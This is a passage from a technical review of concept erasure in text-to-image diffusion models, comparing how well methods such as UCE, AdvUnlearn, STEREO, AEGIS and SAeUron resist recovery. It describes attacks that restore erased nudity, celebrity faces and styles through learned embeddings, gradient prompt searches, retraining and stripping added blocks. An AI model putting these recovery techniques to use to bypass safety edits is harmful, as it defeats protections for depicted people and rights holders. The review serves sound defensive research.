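Training on other objects raised the rate at which UCE's erased objects appeared only from 2.3 to 3.0 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. Yet a learned embedding brought UCE's erased objects back in 71.2 per cent of pictures in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, so on the simple account of erasure, UCE should have been one of the first edits to fail. Stability under further training is therefore not evidence of removal. It is still useful to a developer whose customers will fine-tune the model innocently, but it does not protect against someone who deliberately searches for an embedding.

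Suriyakumar and colleagues offer two reasons for this difference between UCE and MACE. The first is that UCE maps the concept's name directly to something more general, such as "a celebrity", in a single calculation, while MACE mainly adjusts the surrounding words and relies on training for the rest. The second is that UCE changes only the cross-attention weights. To test the second reason, they varied which weights the later training could change. After UCE, training a small LoRA add-on caused no resurgence of the concept. Training all the weights caused a little, and training only the cross-attention weights caused about as much.

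The location of the edits can't be the main reason, however, because in most of these experiments ESD also changed only cross-attention, and it showed some of the greatest resurgence. When ESD edited all the weights instead, it resisted further training only slightly better. The closed-form calculation is a more plausible cause, but that doesn't explain why a matrix computed in one step should withstand further training better than one reached by training.

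A possible explanation starts from what further training does to a cross-attention matrix. Suppose the new prompts have embeddings $e_j$, and $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output for $e_j$. One training step of size $\lambda$ then changes the output for the erased name $c$ by

$$\Delta W\,c = -\lambda\sum_j g_j\,(e_j^{\top}c).$$

Training on new prompts shifts the erased concept only if those prompts overlap with its name and the model gets them wrong. If the model already draws them well, $g_j$ is close to zero and the concept barely shifts, even when the overlap is large.

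The two-dimensional example from earlier can show both cases. The original matrix was the identity, $c = (1,0)$ was the erased concept, and the full edit was

$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Take a related concept, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which should still produce $(0.6, 0.8)$. The edit has spoiled it, and it now produces $(0, 1.4)$. One training step that fully corrects $r$ gives

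$$W'' - (W''r - r)\,r^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.64 & 0.52\end{pmatrix},$$

and $c$ now produces $(0.36, 0.64)$. Over a third of the concept's old signal has returned, though $c$ never appeared in the training.

Now suppose the developer chooses an edit that sends $c$ to the substitute's old output, $(0,1)$, and also leaves $r$ unchanged:

$$W''' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

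Training on $r$ finds no error to correct, so the erasure stays exactly as it was. But the input $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac43)$ produces $(1, 0)$, the concept's full signal. This edit is completely stable under training on $r$ and completely reversible by a search over embeddings. (It also disturbs the substitute's own embedding. With only two dimensions there is no room to avoid that, but real embeddings have hundreds.)

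UCE resembles the second edit because, unlike ESD, it has an explicit preservation term. If this explanation is right, erasing more concepts with ESD should make resurgence worse, because the edit damages more neighbouring concepts and leaves more for later training to repair. Suriyakumar and colleagues did find this increase. EraseDiff fits the explanation less well, since its training also tries to preserve other content and its erased concepts still returned, though it may preserve that content only roughly. A direct test would be to apply UCE with and without its preservation term, then train both models on the same pictures.

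### Retraining on the concept itself

Liu and Zhang trained erased models to produce the target concept. The first version of their paper tests ESD and UCE on ten objects and five artists' styles, and a later version extends the work to six methods. The figures here come from the first version.

One of their two tests uses DreamBooth, a personalisation method that people normally use to teach a generator about a particular pet or possession. It links a rare word to a small set of reference pictures, as textual inversion does, but it changes the model's weights as well. The loss has two parts:

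$$\mathbb{E}\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{new}}, t)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, c_{\text{class}}, t)\big\|^2.$$

The first part trains the model on the reference pictures, with the rare word in the caption. The second uses pictures of the general category, such as dogs, so that the model can still generate other dogs. Liu and Zhang ran this for 500 steps.

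Their other test reverses ESD. Where ESD trains the model away from the concept, this test trains its prediction for the concept's name towards

$$\epsilon(z_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)\big],$$

where $c^*$ is a broader concept, such as "building" for a church, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. It took about 200 steps. The table gives the average rate at which a classifier recognised the ten objects.

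| Erased with | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The original model scored 74.9 per cent, so reversed ESD restored everything ESD had removed. Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased abilities were dormant rather than gone.

The meaning of that result depends on which model computes the training target, which the paper leaves unclear. Its notation suggests the original model, but elsewhere Liu and Zhang describe the signal as coming from inside the erased one. After ESD's negative guidance, the erased model's bracket should point away from the concept, and reinforcing it should strengthen the erasure, so the original model is the more likely source. In that case, the test trains the erased model to copy the original's outputs, which could also teach the concept to a network that had truly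 lost it.

DreamBooth's results vary widely between objects. After UCE erasure and 500 steps of DreamBooth training, chain saws appeared in 98.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 77.3 per cent for the original model, so the reference pictures must have contributed something. Golf balls appeared in only 15 per cent, although before DreamBooth the UCE model had drawn them in 68.5 per cent of pictures when prompted by name, so training directly on a concept evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will draw it.

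For styles, Liu and Zhang used CLIP similarity to a written description. Reversed ESD raised the average for ESD-erased styles from 0.093 to 0.217, almost the same as the original model's 0.219. The DreamBooth scores are much higher, up to 0.971 for Caravaggio. Similarities between images and text are normally far lower than that. In the UCE study, for example, the original model scored about 0.31 on ordinary prompts. The DreamBooth figures probably use a different measure from the other columns, so they aren't good evidence that the styles came back stronger than before.

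Liu and Zhang also timed the tests on one consumer graphics card. DreamBooth took about four minutes and reversed ESD took about six. Both were timed on the cassette player, which the original model drew in only 6.75 per cent of pictures. The times are a fair estimate of how long the training runs, but they give little indication of how long it takes to recover a concept that the original model could draw reliably.

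### Relearning or learning for the first time

DreamBooth is designed to teach models to draw things they have never seen, such as somebody's own dog. If retraining with it brings back an erased object, that doesn't show the object was still in the model. Liu and Zhang call the tension between erasure and personalisation a paradox, but they report no comparison with a model that was never trained on the concept.

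Speed could make that comparison. Train two models on the same pictures in the same way, one with the concept erased and one that never saw it, and count the steps that each needs before a classifier recognises the concept in, say, half of its pictures. One measure of what the erased model kept is

$$R = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{erased}}}{n_{\text{never}}}.$$

If the erased model needs 50 steps and the other model needs 400, $R$ is 0.875, and the erased model had a large head start. If they need 350 and 400, $R$ is 0.125, and most of what the test "recovered" was new learning. A training time of four minutes on a graphics card therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how long the other model takes.

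A low value of $R$ would still be ambiguous. Some edits train the model to avoid a concept, and later training would first have to undo that avoidance. Such a model might retain much of its old knowledge and still relearn the concept slowly, perhaps even more slowly than a model starting from nothing. $R$ also depends on the learning rate and on which weights the tester allows to change, so repeating the comparison under several settings would be sensible.

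The main obstacle is that the control needs a model trained from the start without the concept. This would be enormously expensive for Stable Diffusion, but smaller generators would be enough for a first answer. A less expensive substitute uses only the erased model. The tester teaches it the erased concept and an unfamiliar one of about the same difficulty, such as a character who doesn't appear in the training data, and compares how quickly it learns each. The weakness of this test is that the two concepts may not be equally difficult. To help check this, the tester can see whether the unedited model also learns one kind of thing more easily than the other.

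A different solution is to retrain the model on part of what the edit erased and test it on the rest. Researchers have proposed doing this for language models by training on some of the erased facts and asking about others. If the facts don't imply one another, correct answers about the others must come from information that was in the model before retraining.

Such a split is harder with images because members of a category look so much alike. Retraining a model on 20 garbage trucks teaches it most of what it needs to generate other garbage trucks. Faces work better because one group of people's faces can't be deduced from another's. After erasing 100 celebrities, a tester could retrain the model on 50 of them and prompt for the other 50. The celebrity experiment by Suriyakumar and colleagues comes close to this design and is stricter in one way, since it used none of the erased faces for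 training.

A split test can show that an edit left knowledge behind, but not that it removed everything. If an edit redirects each name separately, as UCE does, retraining on 50 of the 100 erased names might restore only those 50, even if all 100 faces are still in the weights.

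## Erasure methods trained to resist recovery, and what they cost

A developer can run recovery tests while erasing a concept, instead of leaving them to someone else afterwards. They search for inputs that still produce the concept, edit the model so that those inputs stop working, and repeat. The idea comes from adversarial training, which makes image classifiers more reliable by training them on pictures altered to fool them. In general form, the developer tries to solve

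$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{c\,\in\,S} R(\theta,c)\;+\;\lambda\,D(\theta)\Big],$$

where $R$ measures how well the edited model draws the concept when given the input $c$, $S$ is the set of inputs that the search may try, and $D$ is the collateral damage.

If training brought the true inner maximum down to a low value, no input in $S$ could score higher than that, whatever search method a tester used. In practice the inner search is approximate and may miss the worst input, so the value reached in training can be too low. $S$ also usually contains only prompts or text embeddings, so the result doesn't cover changes to the starting noise or activations.

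### Finding the input and blocking it

*Receler* (2023) was an early method of this kind. RECE is the simplest to analyse because it uses formulas for both the search and the edit. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from a model edited with UCE. They look for an embedding $c'$ that makes the edited cross-attention matrices respond as the original ones did to the concept's embedding $c$:

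$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i \big\|W_i^{\text{new}}c' - W_i^{\text{old}}c\big\|^2 + \lambda\|c'\|^2.$$

This has an exact solution. The method erases $c'$ with UCE's formula, derives the next $c'$ from the new matrices, and repeats, using three rounds for nudity and one for artistic styles. The whole process takes about three seconds.

If UCE's correction matrix $M$ is invertible, the solution without the penalty $\lambda\|c'\|^2$ is $M^{-1}c$, the embedding that the algebraic argument about UCE predicted would restore the concept. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, it did restore the concept, but erasing it badly damaged unrelated pictures. They therefore added the penalty, which shortens $c'$. A shorter embedding has less weight in the least-squares formula, so erasing it changes the matrices less.

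In the two-dimensional example, the partial edit left $(10,-9)$ as the input that recovers the concept. The smallest change to the matrix that sends this input to the substitute's output, $(0,1)$, gives approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.045 & 0.050 \\ 0.955 & 0.950 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After the second round, the input $(10,-9)$ no longer works, but one near $(-191,\,192)$, which is twenty times as long, gives exactly the old output. The same reasoning applies to RECE, because its edited matrices are still the original ones multiplied by a correction. Perhaps no prompt can produce an embedding that extreme, but someone who can feed numbers directly into cross-attention can still use one.

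On a standard set of prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the unedited model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Gong and colleagues measured side effects with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the overall statistics of two sets of pictures are more alike. FID relative to the original model's pictures rose only from 1.82 for UCE to 2.82 for RECE.

AdvUnlearn replaces the formulas with training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternate between two problems:

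$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tilde c,t)\big\|^2,$$

$$c_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_e,t)\big\|^2.$$

The second line runs the same kind of search as Prompting4Debugging, with $c_e$ as the concept's name. The first line applies ESD's negative guidance to the prompt that search finds, and its last term keeps the model's responses to ordinary prompts $\tilde c$ unchanged. There were 243 ordinary prompts after a language model screened out any related to the target.

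Zhang and colleagues first tried training without that term, then added it. They were erasing nudity and testing the result with UnlearnDiffAtk. FID here compares the model's pictures with real photographs, and the unedited model scores 16.70.

| Method | Part of the model trained | Recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | denoising network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| Adversarial training, no preservation term | denoising network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
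| AdvUnlearn | denoising network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Training the denoising network with the preservation term restored image quality but lost most of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder worked much better. Zhang and colleagues chose it partly because it is smaller and trains faster, and because earlier research had found that it has a large influence on the generated images. The text encoder also suits this test because every prompt passes through it.

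This version of AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so the denoising network can still generate the concept. Anyone who has the weights can restore the original encoder, or bypass the encoder and supply an embedding directly. For a downloadable model, it offers little more protection than a filter.

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *STEREO*, separate the search from the final edit. The first stage uses adversarial training only to find weaknesses, and collects inputs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ that bring the concept back. The second erases the concept against all of them in a single round of fine-tuning. Schematically, it minimises

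$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta;\,c_k,\,a),$$

where $a$ is an anchor, a second concept that the loss combines with the target in order to limit damage to the rest of the model. A possible advantage over repeated editing is that the damage from successive edits has no chance to build up.

### Reported robustness in 2026

*AEGIS* extends AdvUnlearn's approach. It optimises both an adversarial prompt and the embedding that negative guidance steers away from, keeping that embedding close to what both the original and the edited model associate with the concept. It uses no preservation prompts. To keep the weights near their original values, it instead removes from each erasure step some of the part that would move them further away. This correction starts at zero and grows during training, so that it interferes less with erasure in the early steps.

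The table gives recovery rates for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, mostly from *AEGIS*.

| Method | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 83.10% | 16.70 |
| UCE | 93.62% | 79.58% | 33.10% | 17.10 |
| RECE | 87.32% | 72.54% | 13.38% | 17.61 |
| AdvUnlearn (denoising network) | 80.14% | 64.79% | 59.86% | 19.88 |
| STEREO | 45.77% | 14.08% | 7.04% | 18.27 |
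| SalUn | 19.86% | 11.27% | 7.04% | 33.62 |
| AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 |

AEGIS has the lowest recovery rate in all three tests and an FID close to the unedited model's. RECE improves on UCE mainly against Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't use the erased model's gradients, and hardly at all against the two searches that do.

The comparison is less fair to AdvUnlearn than it looks, because *AEGIS* tested only edits to the denoising network and so left out AdvUnlearn's much better text-encoder version. It also printed that version's FID (19.34) beside the weaker version's recovery rates. The table above uses the FID that Zhang and colleagues gave for the denoising-network version. In *AEGIS*'s results for Van Gogh's style, three baselines have exactly the same scores as three others in two of the tests, which looks like a copying error. The AEGIS method resists recovery less well on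 Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 26.76 per cent of cases, Van Gogh's style in 28 per cent (against 12 on version 1.4) and churches in 16 per cent (against 6).

Two other recent methods report some resistance without training against recovery. GRACE, by Gong and colleagues (a different Gong from RECE's), leaves the original weights alone and adds small adapters to the denoising network. For each chosen layer, it first finds the directions in which activations vary most when the model draws the concept. During generation it measures how much of the current activation lies along those directions:

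$$E = \frac{\|V^{\top}\bar h\|}{\|\bar h\|},$$

where $\bar h$ is the activation averaged over the image and the columns of $V$ are the concept's directions. When $E$ passes a threshold, the layer's adapter switches on and alters the activation. Because the trigger is in the activations, GRACE could in principle respond to a concept that arrived through starting noise or part of a picture.

The Ring-A-Bell attack recovered nudity from GRACE in none of the pictures, but a search over embeddings recovered it in 41.5 per cent. For one singer's face, Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 2 per cent of pictures and the embedding search in 36 per cent. Someone with the weights can also restore the original model by deleting GRACE's adapters, as they can by replacing AdvUnlearn's text encoder.

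The other method edits the cross-attention matrices themselves. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, push the response to the concept's embedding $p_e$ away from its old value but keep it related to a general concept $p_g$, such as "person" for Barack Obama. With $W_0$ as the original matrix and cosine similarity as the measure, the two losses are

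$$\max\big(\mathrm{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_e) - m_1,\,0\big), \qquad \max\!\Big(m_2 - \frac{\mathrm{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\mathrm{sim}(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)},\,0\Big).$$

Both become zero once the response has moved far enough, so nothing pushes the edit further. Chatthee and colleagues compared the method with others at erasing nudity. DUO trains the model on preferences between pictures. CMMD measures how much the edited model's pictures for ordinary captions differ from the original model's, so lower values are better.

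| Method | Before the search | After UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26% | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 41% | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| Push–Pull | 8% | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |
| DUO | 2% | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |

The push–pull edit does the least damage, but UnlearnDiffAtk defeats it in 83 per cent of cases. Chatthee and colleagues present it as a better way to erase concepts. They suggest combining it with STEREO's search stage to make it more robust, but don't report results for that combination.

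### Enough for a stated threat

These methods can be useful without removing a concept completely. Suppose a company offers an image generator through a website and wants to stop people from imitating Van Gogh. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered his style in 2 per cent of cases against AdvUnlearn's text encoder, compared with 36 per cent against ESD and 96 per cent against UCE, and AdvUnlearn raised FID only from 16.70 to 16.96. Two other prompt searches succeeded against AdvUnlearn in at most 6 per cent of cases for each of the six concepts that Zhang and colleagues tried. A visitor to the website would probably do worse than these attacks, since they can't run a gradient search on the company's model or replace its text encoder.

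Training against recovery also doesn't require a theory of where the network stores a concept, which helps when nobody can reliably identify the features that draw a church. The developer needs a search that finds failures and a loss that corrects them. AdvUnlearn's results show how much the choice of weights to train matters, but the developer can make that choice by experiment. Adversarial training can also produce an encoder that is reusable in other models. When Zhang and colleagues moved the encoder trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 into version 1.5, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 16.20 per cent of cases. In DreamShaper, a less similar model, it succeeded in 61.27 per cent, down from 90.14.

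The computation is also manageable, though it can be slow. At the reported 78.57 seconds per iteration, AdvUnlearn's 1,000 iterations take about 22 hours on one graphics card. A version with a one-step inner search takes a little over three hours but raises the recovery rate from 21.13 to 28.87 per cent.

### Safest against the search used in training

A company that relies on such results has to assume that attackers will search in roughly the way the developer did. AdvUnlearn's own tests give some reason to doubt this. An embedding learned by textual inversion succeeded more often than UnlearnDiffAtk for all six concepts. The average success rate was 37 per cent with textual inversion, compared with 9 per cent with UnlearnDiffAtk. For garbage trucks the rates were 44 and 8 per cent, and for Van Gogh's style they were 28 and 2 per cent.

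AdvUnlearn's training already included a search over embeddings, so the rise can't simply be due to preparing only for words. That search adjusts a short addition to the prompt over 30 steps to match the original model's prediction, whereas textual inversion works from pictures. The pictures may also supply some of the recovered content, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The rise therefore reflects a gap in the defence plus an unknown contribution from the pictures.

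In the push–pull comparison, by contrast, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded more often than textual inversion against all five methods in the table, even though searching over embeddings allows more freedom. This is probably because textual inversion learns a single embedding to use with every prompt, while UnlearnDiffAtk adapts its words to each case. No single attack is always the strongest, so resistance to one is a poor guide to resistance to the others.

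STEREO and RECE did worse against kinds of input they had not been trained to resist. Both held up less well when the original model ran the first ten denoising steps than they did against UnlearnDiffAtk, and TINA defeated STEREO far more often than text-based searches did. A developer could add such inputs to $S$, but each addition makes the inner search take more computation and gives the edit more to suppress. The main results for AEGIS come from three searches over prompts, so they don't show how it would do against a learned embedding, starting noise or further training.

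### What the rest of the model loses

Measures of general image quality can understate the harm an edit does, because damage to a few related concepts hardly changes an average over thousands of ordinary captions. Bui and colleagues built a test set of five groups of related concepts, 25 in all, erased concepts from it one at a time, and used a classifier to check 500 pictures of each of the others. The damage was mostly to closely related concepts. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model noticeably worse at drawing other dogs but had little effect on most vehicles, instruments and buildings. The main exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold a church's bells), which got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

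Gong and colleagues measured these nearby losses for GRACE. After erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy, they compared pictures of ordinary dogs with the original model's. FID was 24.5 for GRACE, 35.2 for ESD and 75.4 for MACE. They also erased celebrities in batches. The original model drew recognisable faces for 90.1 per cent of the celebrities who were meant to stay. With GRACE, this was 88.7 per cent after erasing ten people and 83.0 after erasing 50, compared with 86.4 and 78.6 for MACE. Tests that erase a single concept are therefore a poor guide to how much is lost when many are erased.

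How much STEREO appears to degrade a model's pictures depends heavily on the measure. In *AEGIS* its FID is 18.27, better than AdvUnlearn's, but in the push–pull study its CMMD is about ten times ESD's. FID as used in *AEGIS* compares the pictures with real photographs, while CMMD in the other study compares them with what the original model would have drawn. Both results could be accurate, because a model can produce realistic pictures that differ greatly from the original model's. The comparison by Lu and colleagues agrees better with the larger degradation, since a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only about half of STEREO's pictures. *SuMa* (2025) also finds that STEREO withstands a learned embedding but lowers image quality, while AdvUnlearn does not withstand it.

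### Is the trade-off forced?

Some loss is unavoidable if concepts share features. In the two-dimensional example, blocking every possible input means fixing the first output at zero. The related concept $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ can then produce at best $(0, 0.8)$ and loses 36 per cent of its squared length, while a concept at $(0,1)$ loses nothing. If real networks behave similarly, removing springers must worsen images of other spaniels but need not affect images of trucks. This agrees with the local damage Bui and colleagues found.

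Current methods often reduce image quality more than robustness requires. SalUn and AEGIS resist UnlearnDiffAtk to a similar degree, but SalUn's FID is almost twice as high, which means that much of its damage to image quality can't be necessary for robustness. AEGIS's correction, which removes part of each erasure step, improved both robustness and image quality. Without it, recovery rose from 8.45 to 26.24 per cent and FID worsened from 17.43 to 19.84. Applying the correction at full strength from the start improved FID slightly, to 17.31, but raised recovery to 14.08 per cent, so a trade-off remains even with the correction.

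Bui and colleagues found that erasure damages other concepts least when it replaces the target with a closely related concept that isn't a synonym, such as a garbage truck with a moving van. Choosing the replacement this way doesn't by itself make an erasure robust. In *AEGIS*, their method preserves image quality almost perfectly, with an FID of 16.79, but UnlearnDiffAtk recovers nudity from it in 90.14 per cent of cases.

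*SuMa* tries to achieve both robustness and preservation by mapping a whole subspace of embeddings for the target onto a nearby one, so that garbage trucks, for example, become semi-trailer trucks. For narrow concepts such as an object or a celebrity, it claims robustness comparable to STEREO's with much better preservation. When Chatthee and colleagues tried the method on nudity, a much broader concept, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when STEREO was used. Together, the results suggest that the claim may hold only where the target has a close and harmless neighbour.

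Other papers make similar claims on weaker evidence. *TRCE* aims for reliable erasure against metaphors and adversarial prompts without loss of normal generation. In a comparison by *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), it scored 87 per cent on preservation and 0.32 on the harder of two recovery measures, where lower is better. The paper's own method scored 92 per cent and 0.02. But ESD and UCE both scored only 0.20 on the same recovery measure, far below the rates at which UnlearnDiffAtk defeats them elsewhere. Because ESD mostly passes this test, a good score on it can't show that a new method has escaped the trade-off between resisting recovery and preserving normal generation.

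## Removing features from the network and concepts from the training data

A model trained to resist recovery of an erased concept may withstand particular searches for it but still retain it. Researchers have also targeted the concept itself by blocking the internal features that respond to it, zeroing the weights that help generate it, or keeping images of it out of the training data.

### Blocking sparse features

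SAE-Audit used sparse autoencoders to bring concepts back, but researchers had already used them to block concepts. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one autoencoder for objects and one for styles, each on the activations of a single block of layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. To find the features that belong to a concept $c$, they compared each feature's average value $\mu_i$ on activations with the concept ($D_c$) and without it ($D_{\neg c}$):

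$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}.$$

A feature scores highly if it accounts for a large share of the response when the concept is present and a small share otherwise. Very few features score highly, and the method selects about two per object on average.

During generation, the autoencoder sits between two blocks of the network. Whenever a selected feature rises above its usual average, the method changes its value $f_i$ to

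$$\gamma\,\mu_i(D_c)\,f_i, \qquad \gamma < 0,$$

and passes the decoded result on. With $\gamma = -1$ and an average of 0.5, a value of 2 becomes $-1$. The method therefore does more than delete the feature. It subtracts the feature from the activation, much as ESD's negative guidance pushes the image away from a concept.

The features respond to the image as well as to the prompt. Cywiński and Deja could identify the object from features computed in the half of the guidance calculation that receives no prompt. In principle, blocking these features could therefore also suppress a concept introduced through the starting noise.

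SAeUron was tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 styles. When a style was blocked, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8 per cent of pictures and still recognised 98.7 per cent of other styles and 98.1 per cent of objects. Objects were harder to block, because the classifier failed to recognise the target in only 84.2 per cent of pictures and recognised only 76.8 per cent of the styles. Published scores for blocking objects with SAeUron also vary a lot, with two later papers putting the share of styles preserved at 74.1 and 95.6 per cent.

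An autoencoder trained without labels can spread one concept over several features. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, assigned each of 70 concepts to a single feature and added a term to the training loss,

$$-\log \sigma(v_{i_c}),$$

where $v_{i_c}$ is the response of the feature assigned to concept $c$ and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The term rewards a strong response whenever the concept is present. A further term discourages object features and style features from rising and falling together. The developer then has only the strength of the block to tune, which takes seven trials per concept instead of 210.

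Blocking several concepts at once still makes the model much worse at generating other concepts. When Cassano and colleagues blocked nine objects, the targets were missing from 92.4 per cent of pictures, but the classifier's average accuracy on everything else was 60.9 per cent. SAeUron did worse on both measures, at 64 and 48.4 per cent.

A feature can also serve several concepts, so that blocking dogs harms cats. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, describe a method called SAEParate that trains the autoencoder to keep concepts apart. The method summarises each picture as a list of feature values, averaged over the parts that show the concept, and measures the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between the lists for pictures $i$ and $j$. For each pair with the same concept, the added loss is

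$$\log\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau} \;-\; \frac{s_{ij}}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches. It is small when pictures of the same concept have similar feature lists and pictures of other concepts have different ones. SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra layer. In a smaller trial on objects, an ordinary autoencoder suppressed the target in 58.1 per cent of pictures. The new loss alone raised this to 83.8 per cent, the extra layer alone lowered it to 47.5, and the two together reached 95.6. The features selected for different objects no longer overlapped at all.

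### Why good detectors make poor controls

Three of the researchers behind SAEmnesia later co-wrote *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, which shows that sparse features locate a concept well but that editing through them often damages the image. With SAeUron at a typical strength, 27.6 per cent of activation values fell outside the model's normal range.

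This is consistent with how the block works, since feature values are normally zero or positive and the decoder was not trained on the negative values that the block supplies. A feature may also respond reliably to horses without being the direction the network uses to represent a weaker presence of horses.

The proposed alternative uses the features only as a detector. It marks the patches of the activation map where a concept's features are high, then overwrites each one with a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same map, so every value comes from the model's own computation. The table compares the two ways of blocking objects, using the same autoencoders. G-SAE is a labelled autoencoder adapted from work on language models, and SDXL Turbo is a newer generator than Stable Diffusion 1.5. A vision-language model judged whether each picture had visible flaws.

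| Autoencoder and edit | Target not recognised | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised | Pictures with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, features changed | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron, patches replaced | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia, features changed | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia, patches replaced | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE, features changed | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 43.1% |
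| G-SAE, patches replaced | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo, features changed | 13.9% | 85.6% | – | 61.0% |
| SDXL Turbo, patches replaced | 14.4% | 86.1% | – | 8.0% |

Without any block, only 1 or 2 per cent of pictures had flaws. The automatic judge probably understates the difference between SAEmnesia and patch replacement. On 150 pictures, it found flaws in 39.5 per cent of SAEmnesia's, while most of the 18 human judges saw flaws in 90.7 per cent. For patch replacement, the automatic judge found flaws in 14 per cent and most of the human judges saw them in 10 per cent.

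The replacement has to extend beyond the area the detector marks. Without a border of one extra patch, replacement using SAeUron's detector removed the target from only 49.1 per cent of pictures, presumably because neighbouring patches also carry information about the object. Replacement reduced the rate of flaws from 98 to 3.9 per cent when birds were blocked, but only from 56.9 to 52.9 per cent when dogs were blocked. On SDXL Turbo, neither edit erased much, so the low rate of flaws there doesn't show that either edit works well.

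Patch replacement makes the edit cleaner but no closer to removing the concept. Like an output filter, it detects the concept and covers it up, but it does this inside the network, before the image is finished.

### A block that comes off

All these methods leave the generator's weights unchanged. Cassano and colleagues write that detaching the autoencoder "restores the original model exactly", and Kim and colleagues also present easy removal as an advantage. It is useful to a company that wants to change its list of blocked concepts, but if a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the generator without the autoencoder and produce everything it could produce before.

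An edit can therefore act deep inside a network and still be easy to undo. UCE changes only cross-attention matrices, but anyone who downloads the edited model receives the changed versions. SAeUron intervenes on richer internal features, but it leaves the original matrices intact and adds a separate component, which the user can remove. Merging that component into the weights would be difficult because it acts only when a feature passes a threshold, a condition that a single matrix can't reproduce.

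Cywiński and Deja reported a minimal drop in SAeUron's performance when UnlearnDiffAtk searched for adversarial prompts, and concluded that their method was highly robust. But when Cassano and colleagues ran the same attack on SAeUron's object blocks, the share of pictures without the target fell from 83.7 to 34.2 per cent. For SAEmnesia it fell from 97.6 to 57.5 per cent. Patch replacement gave no consistent protection, with shares after the attack of 28.3 and 56.2 per cent.

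But an attacker who can run UnlearnDiffAtk has the weights and would have no reason to search for a prompt when they can easily remove the block. These methods make most sense on a hosted service, where a gradient-free attack like Ring-A-Bell is a better test. Under that attack, the share of images without the target concept fell only from 82.0 to 79.5 per cent for SAeUron and from 97.5 to 97.0 per cent for SAEmnesia, so SAEmnesia may be a strong block on such a service.

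### Pruning the weights that draw a concept

Pruning does change the published weights. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, looked for individual weights that matter more when a concept is present and set them to zero. They worked on the feed-forward layers, which process each location of the image separately. For a weight $W_{ij}$ with input $h_j$, the importance score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|h_j\|_2,$$

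where the norm covers a set of prompts. A large weight with a weak input scores low, and so does a small weight with a strong one.

Chavhan and colleagues scored the network's weights twice, once for prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and once for the same prompts without the style. A weight qualified for removal if it ranked near the top of its row for the first set and scored higher there than for the second. The method collects such weights over the early denoising steps and removes them all. Ten steps out of 50 were usually enough. It deletes about 0.12 per cent of the weights and requires no training. They report that it erases styles, objects and nudity and withstands several attacks, including some that use gradients.

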